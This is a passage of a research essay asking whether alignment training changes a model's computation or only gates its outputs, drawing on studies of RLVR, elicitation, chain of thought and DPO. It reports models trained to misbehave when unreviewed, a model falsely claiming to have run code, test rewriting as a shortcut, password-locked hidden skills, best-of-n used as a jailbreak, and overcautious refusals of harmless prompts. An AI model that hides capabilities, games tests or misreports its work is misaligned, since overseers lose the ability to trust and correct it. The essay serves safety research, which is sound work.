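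The explanation is sound, but it only works if the model already reasons correctly some of the time, because otherwise there would be nothing to reinforce. It therefore shows that RLVR improves reasoning, but not that the reasoning is new. The experiment is better evidence of novelty, although it covers one pair of models and uses a small model to judge difficult mathematics. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within the first 20 steps. Such quick progress is easier to explain if the base model could nearly do the reasoning already.

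*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a falling pass@k is evidence about new skills. RLVR commonly draws eight attempts per training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is already indistinguishable from 100%. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it solves fewer other problems. In the paper's run on a 7B mathematics model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems) raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

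Despite that decline, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts were solved after training, while a larger number that it had solved no longer were. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These results are a fair objection to reading too much into an average, but they don't show that the newly solved problems were previously out of reach. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% fails 256 times in a row about 28% of the time.

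In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument that RLVR builds new skills. They invented four algebraic systems that could not have appeared in pretraining data. In one, a state is three letters, and the model combines two states by adding the letters in each position, wrapping round after Z. For example, combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations in a row.

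Their explanation is that the success rates of the steps multiply, so a moderate improvement in each step can make a nearly hopeless problem solvable. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 17%. In the experiment, 22.6% of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training became reliably solvable, which the team defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on those problems was about 60%. Accuracy on the separate steps also predicted success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

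Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR creates capabilities, but they define a capability by how often the model succeeds. At the 0.24% success rate in their own example, a model would fail all 128 of 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but would solve the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Whether the same model seems to have the skill before training therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

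The dispute is therefore partly about words. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) separates three effects that a single reward for correct answers combines: preserving rare solutions, making existing ones reliable, and discovering new ones. Most of the measured gains seem to come from making existing solutions reliable. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, at least for arithmetic, where RLVR changed the distribution of outputs but not the network's internal representations of reasoning errors.

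Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, which scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage of training. A related model with 104 billion parameters scored 65.3%. The paper attributes the larger model's higher score to its base model's broader knowledge. That explanation would fit the view that RLVR mostly works with what pretraining provides, but single-attempt scores can't rule out that the model learned new skills during RLVR.

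Premise 2 depends on what alignment training had a chance to act on. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If alignment training samples 16 answers to a relevant prompt, there is only about a 4% chance that any of them contains a complete, working plan for the reward model to penalise. Training would act mostly on failed attempts. It might still teach the model to refuse the request outright or to avoid the individual steps, and this might generalise to the complete plan, but the working plan itself would receive almost no direct correction. A better prompt that raised each step to 70% would then produce the plan in about one answer out of six, without any change to the weights. In this case, alignment training acted on a model that had the parts of the computation but did not yet combine them reliably.

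### Evidence from very small changes to the weights

Sampling is a clumsy way to look for a latent skill, because a skill that rarely shows up looks like a lucky guess. Another way is to fine-tune the model while tightly limiting changes to its weights. If a tiny change is enough to produce a skill, the rest of the skill must have come from the weights that stayed fixed.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters take up 200 bytes, roughly the length of two sentences. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. The pattern held across task formats, model sizes and model families, and for reasoning models.

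This is probably the best support for premise 2, but the experiments change the model's weights, so they show that a skill is present without showing that any prompt can bring it out. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) studied this difference by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to bring the skill out without it. Fine-tuning worked best, but few-shot prompting and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer for it) also worked reasonably well. Prompting was enough to recover the skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. These models may be harder to prompt than ordinary ones because they were trained to hide a skill, but the results still show that a failed prompt doesn't prove a skill is absent.

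Prompts can also supply a skill. A prompt with a manual for an unfamiliar programming language gives the model knowledge that its weights may lack, so good code in that language wouldn't show that the skill was already in the model. A request to "think step by step" contains no such knowledge, so any improvement has to come from the weights and the extra steps the model then takes. Few-shot examples fall somewhere in between, since they may either identify a task the model can already do or teach it a new rule.

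When a model learns a skill from little data, we may also wrongly conclude that it already had the skill. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) trained 12 small models, with 20 to 300 million parameters, on text without any documents on astronomy, in the programming language Rust, or in Chinese. When the missing subject was added back, 11 of the 12 closed half of the accuracy gap with only 1.9% to 7.5% of the subject's text that a model starting from scratch would have needed. They had no earlier training on the subject, but they had become good at learning from text in general, so a small amount was enough.

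That result weakens the argument that a model must already have known something because it learned it quickly. It weakens the few-parameter experiments less, because they limit how much the model can store, not how much data it trains on. A model that learns Rust from a small set of documents can still change all of its weights, which is impossible when only a hundred parameters are trained. The safest reading is that successful fine-tuning with few examples is ambiguous, while success with very few parameters is decent evidence that most of the competence was already there. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for this difference between surfacing a capability and teaching one.

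A similar method works on behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One model flattered users, and another left out obvious risks. They also trained a well-behaved counterpart for each. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers per attack from each model. They then fine-tuned every model on open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters. The models that already had the hidden behaviour learned it faster than their counterparts.

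The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, though ordinary test prompts don't show this. Updating 5% of the trainable parameters produced 64% as much fabrication as unrestricted fine-tuning did. The same limited update produced no lashing out at users and no recommending of hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had not found in the model. Updating all the parameters removed the difference, because the model could then learn anything. Kane and colleagues have not tested the method in a realistic safety audit, but their result is evidence against inferring from a thousand clean samples that a model has no bad behaviour to elicit.

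### What selection does to trained values

Picking one answer out of many samples changes what the user receives. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The weights stay the same, but the answers that come out follow a new distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit on how far it can move from the model's own:

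KL( best-of-n ‖ model ) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the expression by ranking all possible answers by score and giving each one a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's probability below it. A single sample is equally likely to fall at any position. The position of the highest-scoring of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. The factor n contributes log n, and the average of (n − 1) log u is −(n − 1)/n.

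This calculation treats answers as a continuum, so that no two samples are the same. Beirami and colleagues show that the expression is only an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n can never move the distribution by more than log 2, about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is nearly exact when every possible answer has a probability far below 1/n², which may well be true of long texts.

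The bound grows slowly, from 3.6 for 100 samples to 5.9 for 1,000 (using natural logarithms). But KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when some rare answers become much more likely, and safety often depends on rare answers. The density n·u^(n−1) is never larger than n, so best-of-n can make any particular answer at most n times as likely. The increase is close to that limit for a rare answer that the scorer ranks at the top. If alignment training has made such an answer twenty times rarer, a user who draws 20 samples and keeps the best can bring it back to about its old frequency. Beirami and colleagues cite two studies that use best-of-n as an effective jailbreak.

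A harder case is one where the user has no wish to get bad behaviour. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and keeps any answer that passes the tests. The model can pass by fixing the bug, or by taking a forbidden shortcut such as rewriting the tests. Suppose also that alignment training has cut these shortcuts from 1% of samples to 0.05%. This fits what the KL-regularised objective would lead us to expect, because a penalised answer becomes rarer without disappearing. If the programmer's selector sees only whether the tests pass, the share of shortcuts among the answers it keeps is

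shortcuts / (shortcuts + honest successes)

The numbers are illustrative and assume that every shortcut passes the tests.

| | Easier task: honest successes are 1% of samples | Harder task: honest successes are 0.01% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training (shortcuts 1%) | 50% of kept answers are shortcuts | 99% |
| After alignment training (shortcuts 0.05%) | about 5% | about 83% |

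Alignment training made shortcuts twenty times rarer in both columns. Selection preserved that improvement, since the odds of a shortcut against an honest success fell by the same factor on both tasks. That is enough to make most of the kept answers honest on the easier task, but honest success is so rare on the harder task that most of the kept answers there are still shortcuts.

People are also more likely to sample heavily on the harder task, since they don't need a thousand more samples when the model fixes the bug on its first attempt. As tasks get harder, honest fixes become rarer, but rewriting a test takes about the same effort however difficult the bug is. On the harder task only 0.06% of samples pass at all, so the programmer would need about 5,000 samples for a 95% chance of getting one that does. That is a lot of samples for one bug, but far fewer than the million that AlphaCode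 drew for a programming problem.

Trained values can therefore influence every sample without controlling the selected result. This would be true even if they shaped the model's plans from the first step, as long as a small share of plans still went wrong. To keep shortcuts down to 1% of the kept answers on the harder task, training would have to reduce them to about 0.0001% of samples, ten thousand times rarer than at the start. Developers would also struggle to confirm a rate that low, because they would expect only one shortcut in a million samples.

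Improving the selector would probably take less work. If a reviewer or a second program caught 95% of the shortcuts, their share on the harder task would fall from 83% to 20%. If the model chose among its own answers, its values might help, but only if it detected the shortcut and ranked the answer lower because of it.

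## Chain of thought: computation no single pass performs

Asking a model to reason step by step lengthens the computation behind each answer, which repeated sampling does not do. The model can then reach results that no single pass through the network could produce. This makes it less clear what it means to say, as in premise 2, that the computation already existed during alignment training.

### How written tokens lengthen a computation

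Nearly all large language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions (a step called attention) and then processes it. Since the number of layers is fixed, one run through them (a forward pass) can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

Suppose a prompt lists five pointers in jumbled order (4→9, 6→3, 9→1, 3→8, 1→6) and asks where we end up if we start at 4 and follow all five. The correct path is 4, 9, 1, 6, 3, 8. An attention step can find the pointer that starts at 4 and fetch the 9. But the network can't look up 9 until it has that result, so the next lookup has to happen in a later layer. If each lookup takes one layer and the network has three layers, a single pass gets as far as 6 and has to guess the rest. Cleverer methods join pointers in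 parallel, but they also run out of layers on a long enough chain.

With a chain of thought, the same network needs only one lookup per pass:

1. The first pass looks up 4 and writes 9.
2. Software adds the 9 to the text. The second pass reads it in the first layer, like any other token, looks it up and writes 1.
3. Three more passes write 6, 3 and 8.

With the same weights, the network can now follow any chain that fits in its context window, as long as it makes no mistakes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. A number that took three layers to compute is available to the first layer of the next pass.

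A model can return the output of its late layers to its early layers only by writing a token. Later passes can also read activations from earlier positions, but each layer receives only what the layers below it produced. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, conclude that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought. A 60-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence, compared with 60 for an immediate answer. But each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits when there are 100,000 possible tokens.

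Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to combine a series of reorderings of five objects. The models could solve the task with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. To check whether the steps helped only by providing more information during training, the team also trained models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. Those models did not solve the task well either.

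### What the theorems prove

Theorists study these limits by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are abstract diagrams of logic gates, unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers find in networks. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that Boolean circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

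*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
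| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and everything a Turing machine can do in time proportional to n; nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. To simulate one, the network writes a token for each step, recording the machine's new state, the symbol written and the direction moved. On the next pass, the network adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position, then retrieves the symbol the machine last wrote there. So t tokens can reproduce t steps of any such machine.

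A very short chain adds little. Li and colleagues explain that there are only polynomially many possible chains of about log n tokens, so a shallow circuit could check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects later results that also place transformers with logarithmic chains in TC⁰, at least for some versions of the transformer.

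The results in the table depend on different assumptions. The limits on what transformers can do assume that the network stores numbers with about log n bits of precision. The constructions showing what they can do with linear or polynomial chains also require an idealised form of attention, in which each position can look only at earlier positions and not at itself, and a slightly altered version of the normalisation that transformers apply between operations. Li and colleagues instead assume a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. They prove that a transformer with T written steps can then reproduce any Boolean circuit with T gates, but their theorem allows a different network for each input length.

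The claim that chain of thought adds power in Merrill and Sabharwal's setting also depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P. So it is very probable, but not proven, that a transformer without written steps can't decide, for example, whether a path connects two points in a large network of one-way links.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without relying on the conjecture. Its task is close to the pointer example: the network applies L functions in sequence, and each needs the previous result. A transformer with L layers can do this only if its size grows as some power of the prompt length, n. Adding one layer removes this requirement, and so does writing out L steps, even for a transformer with a single layer. However, the exponent is tiny. The theorem rules out only networks in which the number of attention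 heads times their dimension times the bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)). For one layer and a million-token prompt, that limit is about 2.4, and any real network is far larger. The proof establishes the general pattern but doesn't show where a particular model will fail.

### Possible networks and trained networks

The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, because the researchers construct them by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal state that training won't necessarily find them. The limits hold for any weights, including trained ones, but they describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. A real model has a finite context window and may handle every case its users care about in a single pass.

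Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, so the table gives no reason why a transformer should need written steps to do it. Yet Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that small transformers trained on binary numbers of up to 16 digits failed to generalise when they had to answer directly. The middle digits of the product were the main difficulty, because they depend on so many of the input digits. With written steps, the same kind of network succeeded at every length tested, so the obstacle to answering directly was apparently in learning.

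Parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, follows the same pattern. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for parity when the network writes intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues prove that, for a simplified form of attention, no polynomial number of filler dots can replace real intermediate results in computing parity.

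A single pass can still perform many steps of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between points where people can read its intermediate results. According to the paper, this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, it calculates upper limits from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion one. Long serial reasoning therefore has to leave some trace in the text, but a short inference can take place entirely between two tokens.

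### Steps and whole computations

When a user asks a new question, a model's chain of thought may follow a sequence of steps that never occurred during alignment training. Premise 2 is therefore often false of chain of thought if it means that the whole computation was run during that training, though it is true if it means only that every step was available, since the weights were available.

A universal Turing machine can run any program placed on its tape. By Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a network with one fixed set of weights could simulate such a machine, and so run any program in its prompt, given enough written steps. Suppose a developer aligned this network using thousands of harmless programs. Training would have covered every basic operation the network ever performs, and a harmful program would only put those operations in a new order. "The computation was already there"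 would then be true of every program, so it would be no reason to think any of them safe. Real language models are much less orderly, but they also build long computations out of steps they reuse across many tasks.

Premise 3 holds only if alignment training ran the whole computation, or computations similar enough for the training to carry over. Often a chain of reasoning leads to a harmful conclusion although no single step is harmful. For example, a factory might ask a model how to reduce complaints from its neighbours. The model reasons that the neighbours complain when pollution readings are high, that the readings come from sensors on the factory's own fence, and that a technician can recalibrate those sensors. A rater who saw any one of these steps alone would have no reason to mark it down, but together they lead to falsified pollution data. Alignment training can penalise that plan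 directly only if the model produces it during training.

Developers can train models on long tasks, as they do in RLVR, but no amount of training could cover every chain. With ten sensible options at each of 50 steps, there are 10^50 possible chains. Premise 3 therefore depends on trained values generalising properly to conclusions that no training run reached.

### Harmful objectives that a model must infer

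Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested this kind of generalisation. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection in two forms. One stated the request in full, and the other required the model to infer it by combining fragments scattered through the text. Both forms ended with the same neutral question. An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and they counted an answer as unsafe only if it got a 5 for fulfilling the harmful objective. "Safe" therefore includes incomplete and confused answers as well as refusals.

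The clearest comparison involves R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and two versions of it that other researchers had trained specifically for safety.

| Model | Safe when stated in full | Safe when inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH training | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 training | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

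Both safety-trained versions handled every stated request safely, but SafePATH failed on about 18% of the inferred objectives and STAR-1 on 45%. Both still improved on the original model, so the training carried over to some extent. Some of the improvement may be plain caution, because both versions also refused more than a third of a set of harmless prompts.

Fifteen larger and better-known models showed a similar gap. With no surrounding text, they were safe on an average of 100% of stated requests and about 55% of inferred objectives. When the material was spread through 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, the averages fell to 95% and 42%. At that length, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was safe on all the stated requests and about 78% of the inferred objectives, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash was safe on 55% and 6%. All fifteen models date from before 2026, and newer ones may do better.

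The models seem to have had little trouble working out what the text implied. An answer counted as unsafe only if it fulfilled the objective, so each unsafe answer is evidence that the model had understood it. Fu and colleagues also built harmless objectives in the same way and gave them to GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which reconstructed between 95% and 100% of those it had to infer. This suggests that confusion doesn't explain most of its safe answers on the harmful objectives, although the harmful and harmless cases may differ in other ways.

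It is less certain that inference caused the drop in safety. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on these requests or very similar ones, which would inflate the scores for stated requests. Scattered fragments are also unusual input, and models may behave worse on unusual input even when they don't have to infer anything. Several of the fifteen models normally answer without a long chain of thought, so the overall averages reflect inference in general more than written reasoning.

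### Can a general value judge any written conclusion?

A defender of premise 3 can reply that trained values can apply to a computation that didn't occur during alignment training. Once the model has written "recalibrate the sensors so that the readings stay low", that sentence is ordinary text, available to the next pass from the first layer. A model that has learned to object to fraud in a user's request could object to it here too, however many steps led up to it. On this view, chain of thought makes a model safer because it puts conclusions into text, the form that alignment training mostly dealt with.

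Fu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning effort support this reply. For GPT-oss-120b with 64,000 tokens of text, the share of safe answers on inferred objectives rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no surrounding text, it rose from 72% to 91% and 92%. The team also examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b with 16,000 tokens of text:

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Warned, but complied |
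|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The largest change was in recognising harm, as we would expect if the reply is right. If values acted only on the user's wording, more reasoning about the same prompt should not have helped so much. But these figures describe whole answers and don't show how the tendency to refuse changes along the way. Extra reasoning may also have helped in other ways, such as by giving the model more chances to correct itself.

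But the reply assumes that the model writes the conclusion down. A model can combine a few facts between two tokens and start on the answer without stating its objective. At low effort, GPT-oss-20b wrote only about 50 words of reasoning on average, which left little room to state the objective explicitly. Longer reasoning makes an explicit statement more likely, but nothing in the architecture guarantees one.

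The reply also holds only if recognising harm is enough to stop it. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-20b still warned about the harm and then complied in 10% of cases. In those answers, the trained value influenced the text but did not prevent the model from complying.

So these models probably have a general value of this kind, but it is unreliable. A more direct test would separate the reasoning traces in which the model plainly states the harmful objective from those in which it never does. If the reply is right, models should be almost as safe in the first group as they are when a user states the request outright. GPT-oss-20b gave warnings before complying, so it is doubtful that this model would pass.

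## Values as an output gate: evidence from weights and activations

GPT-oss-20b sometimes warned about harm and then complied, so its trained value changed the wording of the answer but not how the model did the task. A refusal is harder to interpret because the text looks the same whether the model worked out the harmful answer and withheld it or never started working it out. Researchers have compared the weights and activations of models before and after alignment training to tell these cases apart. Their results bear directly on premise 3, that trained values influence how a computation proceeds.

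### What the gating hypothesis predicts

Suppose that a base model, given an input x, computes a result f(x) in some of its layers and then writes it out. According to the gating hypothesis, the aligned model still computes f(x), and its answer is

g( f(x), x )

where g is something that alignment training added. It can pass the result on, reword it or replace it with a refusal, but it has no effect on how the network reached f(x).

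If values act as an output gate g applied to f(x), then f(x) should be readable from the activations during a refusal, and removing g should bring back the old behaviour. The gate can come before the last layer, since a network may finish computing f(x) halfway through. Under the conditioning account, by contrast, training has changed f itself.

Training could also bypass the circuit for f, which fits neither description well. It would shift the network's early activations so that, on a given prompt, the circuit never receives the input that activates it. The circuit's weights would be intact, but the computation wouldn't happen. Bypassing makes premise 3 true only in a weak sense, because training has changed what the network computes, but another prompt might still activate the circuit. Evidence that a skill's weights survived alignment training is therefore not enough to establish gating,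 because bypassing would also leave them intact.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

An older, looser version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns most of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly makes superficial adjustments. Zhou and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2023 after finding that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant, which they called LIMA. Urial went further by putting a few example answers in the prompt, which made a base model behave much more like an aligned one without additional training.

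Both results show that alignment can require little training, but this doesn't mean its effects are superficial. A thousand examples might teach a network to format its answers politely, or they might change an early step that affects everything after it.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter. In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction-following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well. In checkpoints saved during training, strong performance often still took megabytes or gigabytes after pretraining, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. These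 figures support the claim that the skills come from pretraining. But they measure how much information it takes to reach a skill, and a few bytes can change a computation a lot if they act early enough.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment directly in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. The last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, h, and a matrix W (the output head) turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The team froze all the layers of the base Llama 2 models and trained only a correction to W, so that the modified models would copy the token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, the aligned version. The modified models could therefore get closer to Llama 2 Chat only by converting the base model's h into scores differently.

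| Model | School mathematics, correct | Toxicity score | AdvBench harm score | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 3.84 | 34% |
| 7B base with new output head | 14.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
| 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 4.34 | 23% |
| 13B base with new output head | 22.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 55% |
| 13B Chat | 32.4% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 71% |

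The new head reproduced the whole improvement on toxicity and on AdvBench's harmful requests. On average it reproduced 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. One mathematics problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new head, it worked step by step and got the three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894. Llama 2 Chat got the correct total, $694.

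This is the strongest evidence for gating from a whole assistant model, but it shows only that a change in the last step could produce Llama 2 Chat's refusals on these prompts. It doesn't show that Llama 2 Chat produces them that way, because the head learned to copy the model's outputs, not its internal workings. The correction is also large. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and the 7B version has 4,096 numbers in h, so the correction has about 131 million adjustable weights. The harmful requests were also undisguised. The new head may do much worse than Llama 2 Chat on disguised ones, because it can use only the signs of harm present in the base model's final state.

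The part of the improvement that the head did not reproduce is also weak evidence for conditioning. In mathematics, Chen and colleagues attribute that part to better reasoning and better use of context, which are skills rather than values. The gap on TruthfulQA is more relevant, because a tendency to give true answers is closer to honesty. For the 13B model, the head did not reproduce a third of that improvement. Honesty may therefore depend more than refusal does on changes inside the network, although a test of factual accuracy also measures knowledge.

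Their results also count against the original 2023 claim, at least on safety. When they fine-tuned the 7B model on LIMA's examples, its harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63. The examples apparently taught the model to be helpful but not when to refuse.

### Wrappers in small, controlled models

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models simple enough that they knew what each one had learned. They define a capability by what a linear readout can recover from some layer of the network, so a model can have a capability that never appears in its answers.

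In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. Nearly all the pretraining examples involved counting the letter a, and about one in a thousand involved counting b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model kept counting a and added one instead of learning to count b, so it failed on strings without that pattern. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. It corresponds closely to g in the gating hypothesis, and the old count corresponds to f.

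Three kinds of evidence supported this account:

- Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, and the model got worse at its new task.
- A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from activations, could still recover the count of a from the fine-tuned network.
- Retraining the model to count a took less time than teaching the skill to a comparable model that had learned only to count b.

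Reviving old capabilities took between 100 and 3,000 training iterations, depending on the case, compared with 4,500 for the model that started without the skill, although the paper's abstract describes revival "after only a few gradient steps". The 3,000 figure is for models that had rarely practised counting b in pretraining, the same condition in which the wrappers appeared. Revival in that condition still saved training, but only about a third.

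Jain and colleagues repeated the test on more realistic models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. Before retraining, one fine-tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 iterations of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 300, it was 69% and 44%. Several other fine-tuned versions still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before retraining, so the fine-tuning had barely suppressed them.

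The counting task also favours gating more than refusal does, because the network must still count a in order to add one to the result. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison only has to recognise what the user wants, and nothing in training rewards it for working out the recipe. The experiment therefore shows that networks keep and reuse an old computation when it is useful, but not whether they keep running one that isn't.

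Fine-tuning did not always produce a wrapper, even in these models. The old count was harder to recover with the probe when the fine-tuning rate was ten times the lowest one tested and the model had little pretraining practice on the new letter. Because the result depends on these settings, it may not carry over from one training recipe to another.

### Competence hidden on purpose

In any experiment that revives a skill through more training, the final scores can't show whether the training uncovered the skill or taught it again. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden competence is known in advance. Like the models in *The Elicitation Game*, these password-locked models show their skill only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model.

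They distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical examples of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself, would get it to give such answers.

Fine-tuning without the password usually brought the hidden skill back. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often restored most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one set of problems also unlocked performance on other sets, including some locked with a different password.

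Password-locked models show that training can make a network perform poorly on a wide range of prompts while it keeps its full competence. They are weaker evidence about ordinary alignment training, because locking explicitly rewards a model for keeping the skill available behind the password. But ordinary training similarly rewards a model for using knowledge in one context and withholding it in another, since developers want it to answer a pharmacist's question about lethal doses and refuse a poisoner's. This encourages the model to keep the knowledge and learn when to show it.

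### What DPO changes in a network that produces toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what preference training changes inside a network, which the wrapper experiments and the password-locked models do not show. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

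Their analysis relies on how a neuron in a transformer works. The layers share a running list of numbers, x, which each layer reads and adds to. A neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v, and it adds

σ(x · k) × v

to the running list, where σ is a function that gives a large result when x and k match well and a result near zero when they don't. The key therefore determines when the neuron becomes active, and the value determines what it contributes. Lee and colleagues first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely.

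DPO barely changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the direction is unchanged. But the toxic neurons were less active, because tiny changes to neurons in earlier layers had combined to shift x away from the regions where the toxic neurons' keys match. When the researchers enlarged those regions for a handful of neurons, toxicity returned to its original level.

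Such small changes can matter because training finds changes that add up. Ten layers of GPT-2 medium contain 40,960 neurons. If a weight change makes each of them add 0.0001 in the same direction, x moves by about 4.1 in that direction. If the changes pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel and x would move by about 0.02. The size of a typical weight change is therefore a poor measure of how much the function has changed.

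This study fits bypassing better than gating, although people often cite it as evidence for gating. The shift came before the toxic neurons, so they contributed less to the computation. The network did not work out a toxic continuation and then block it at the end. DPO had therefore changed how the computation ran, as premise 3 requires, but the toxic neurons were still available to anything that could push x back.

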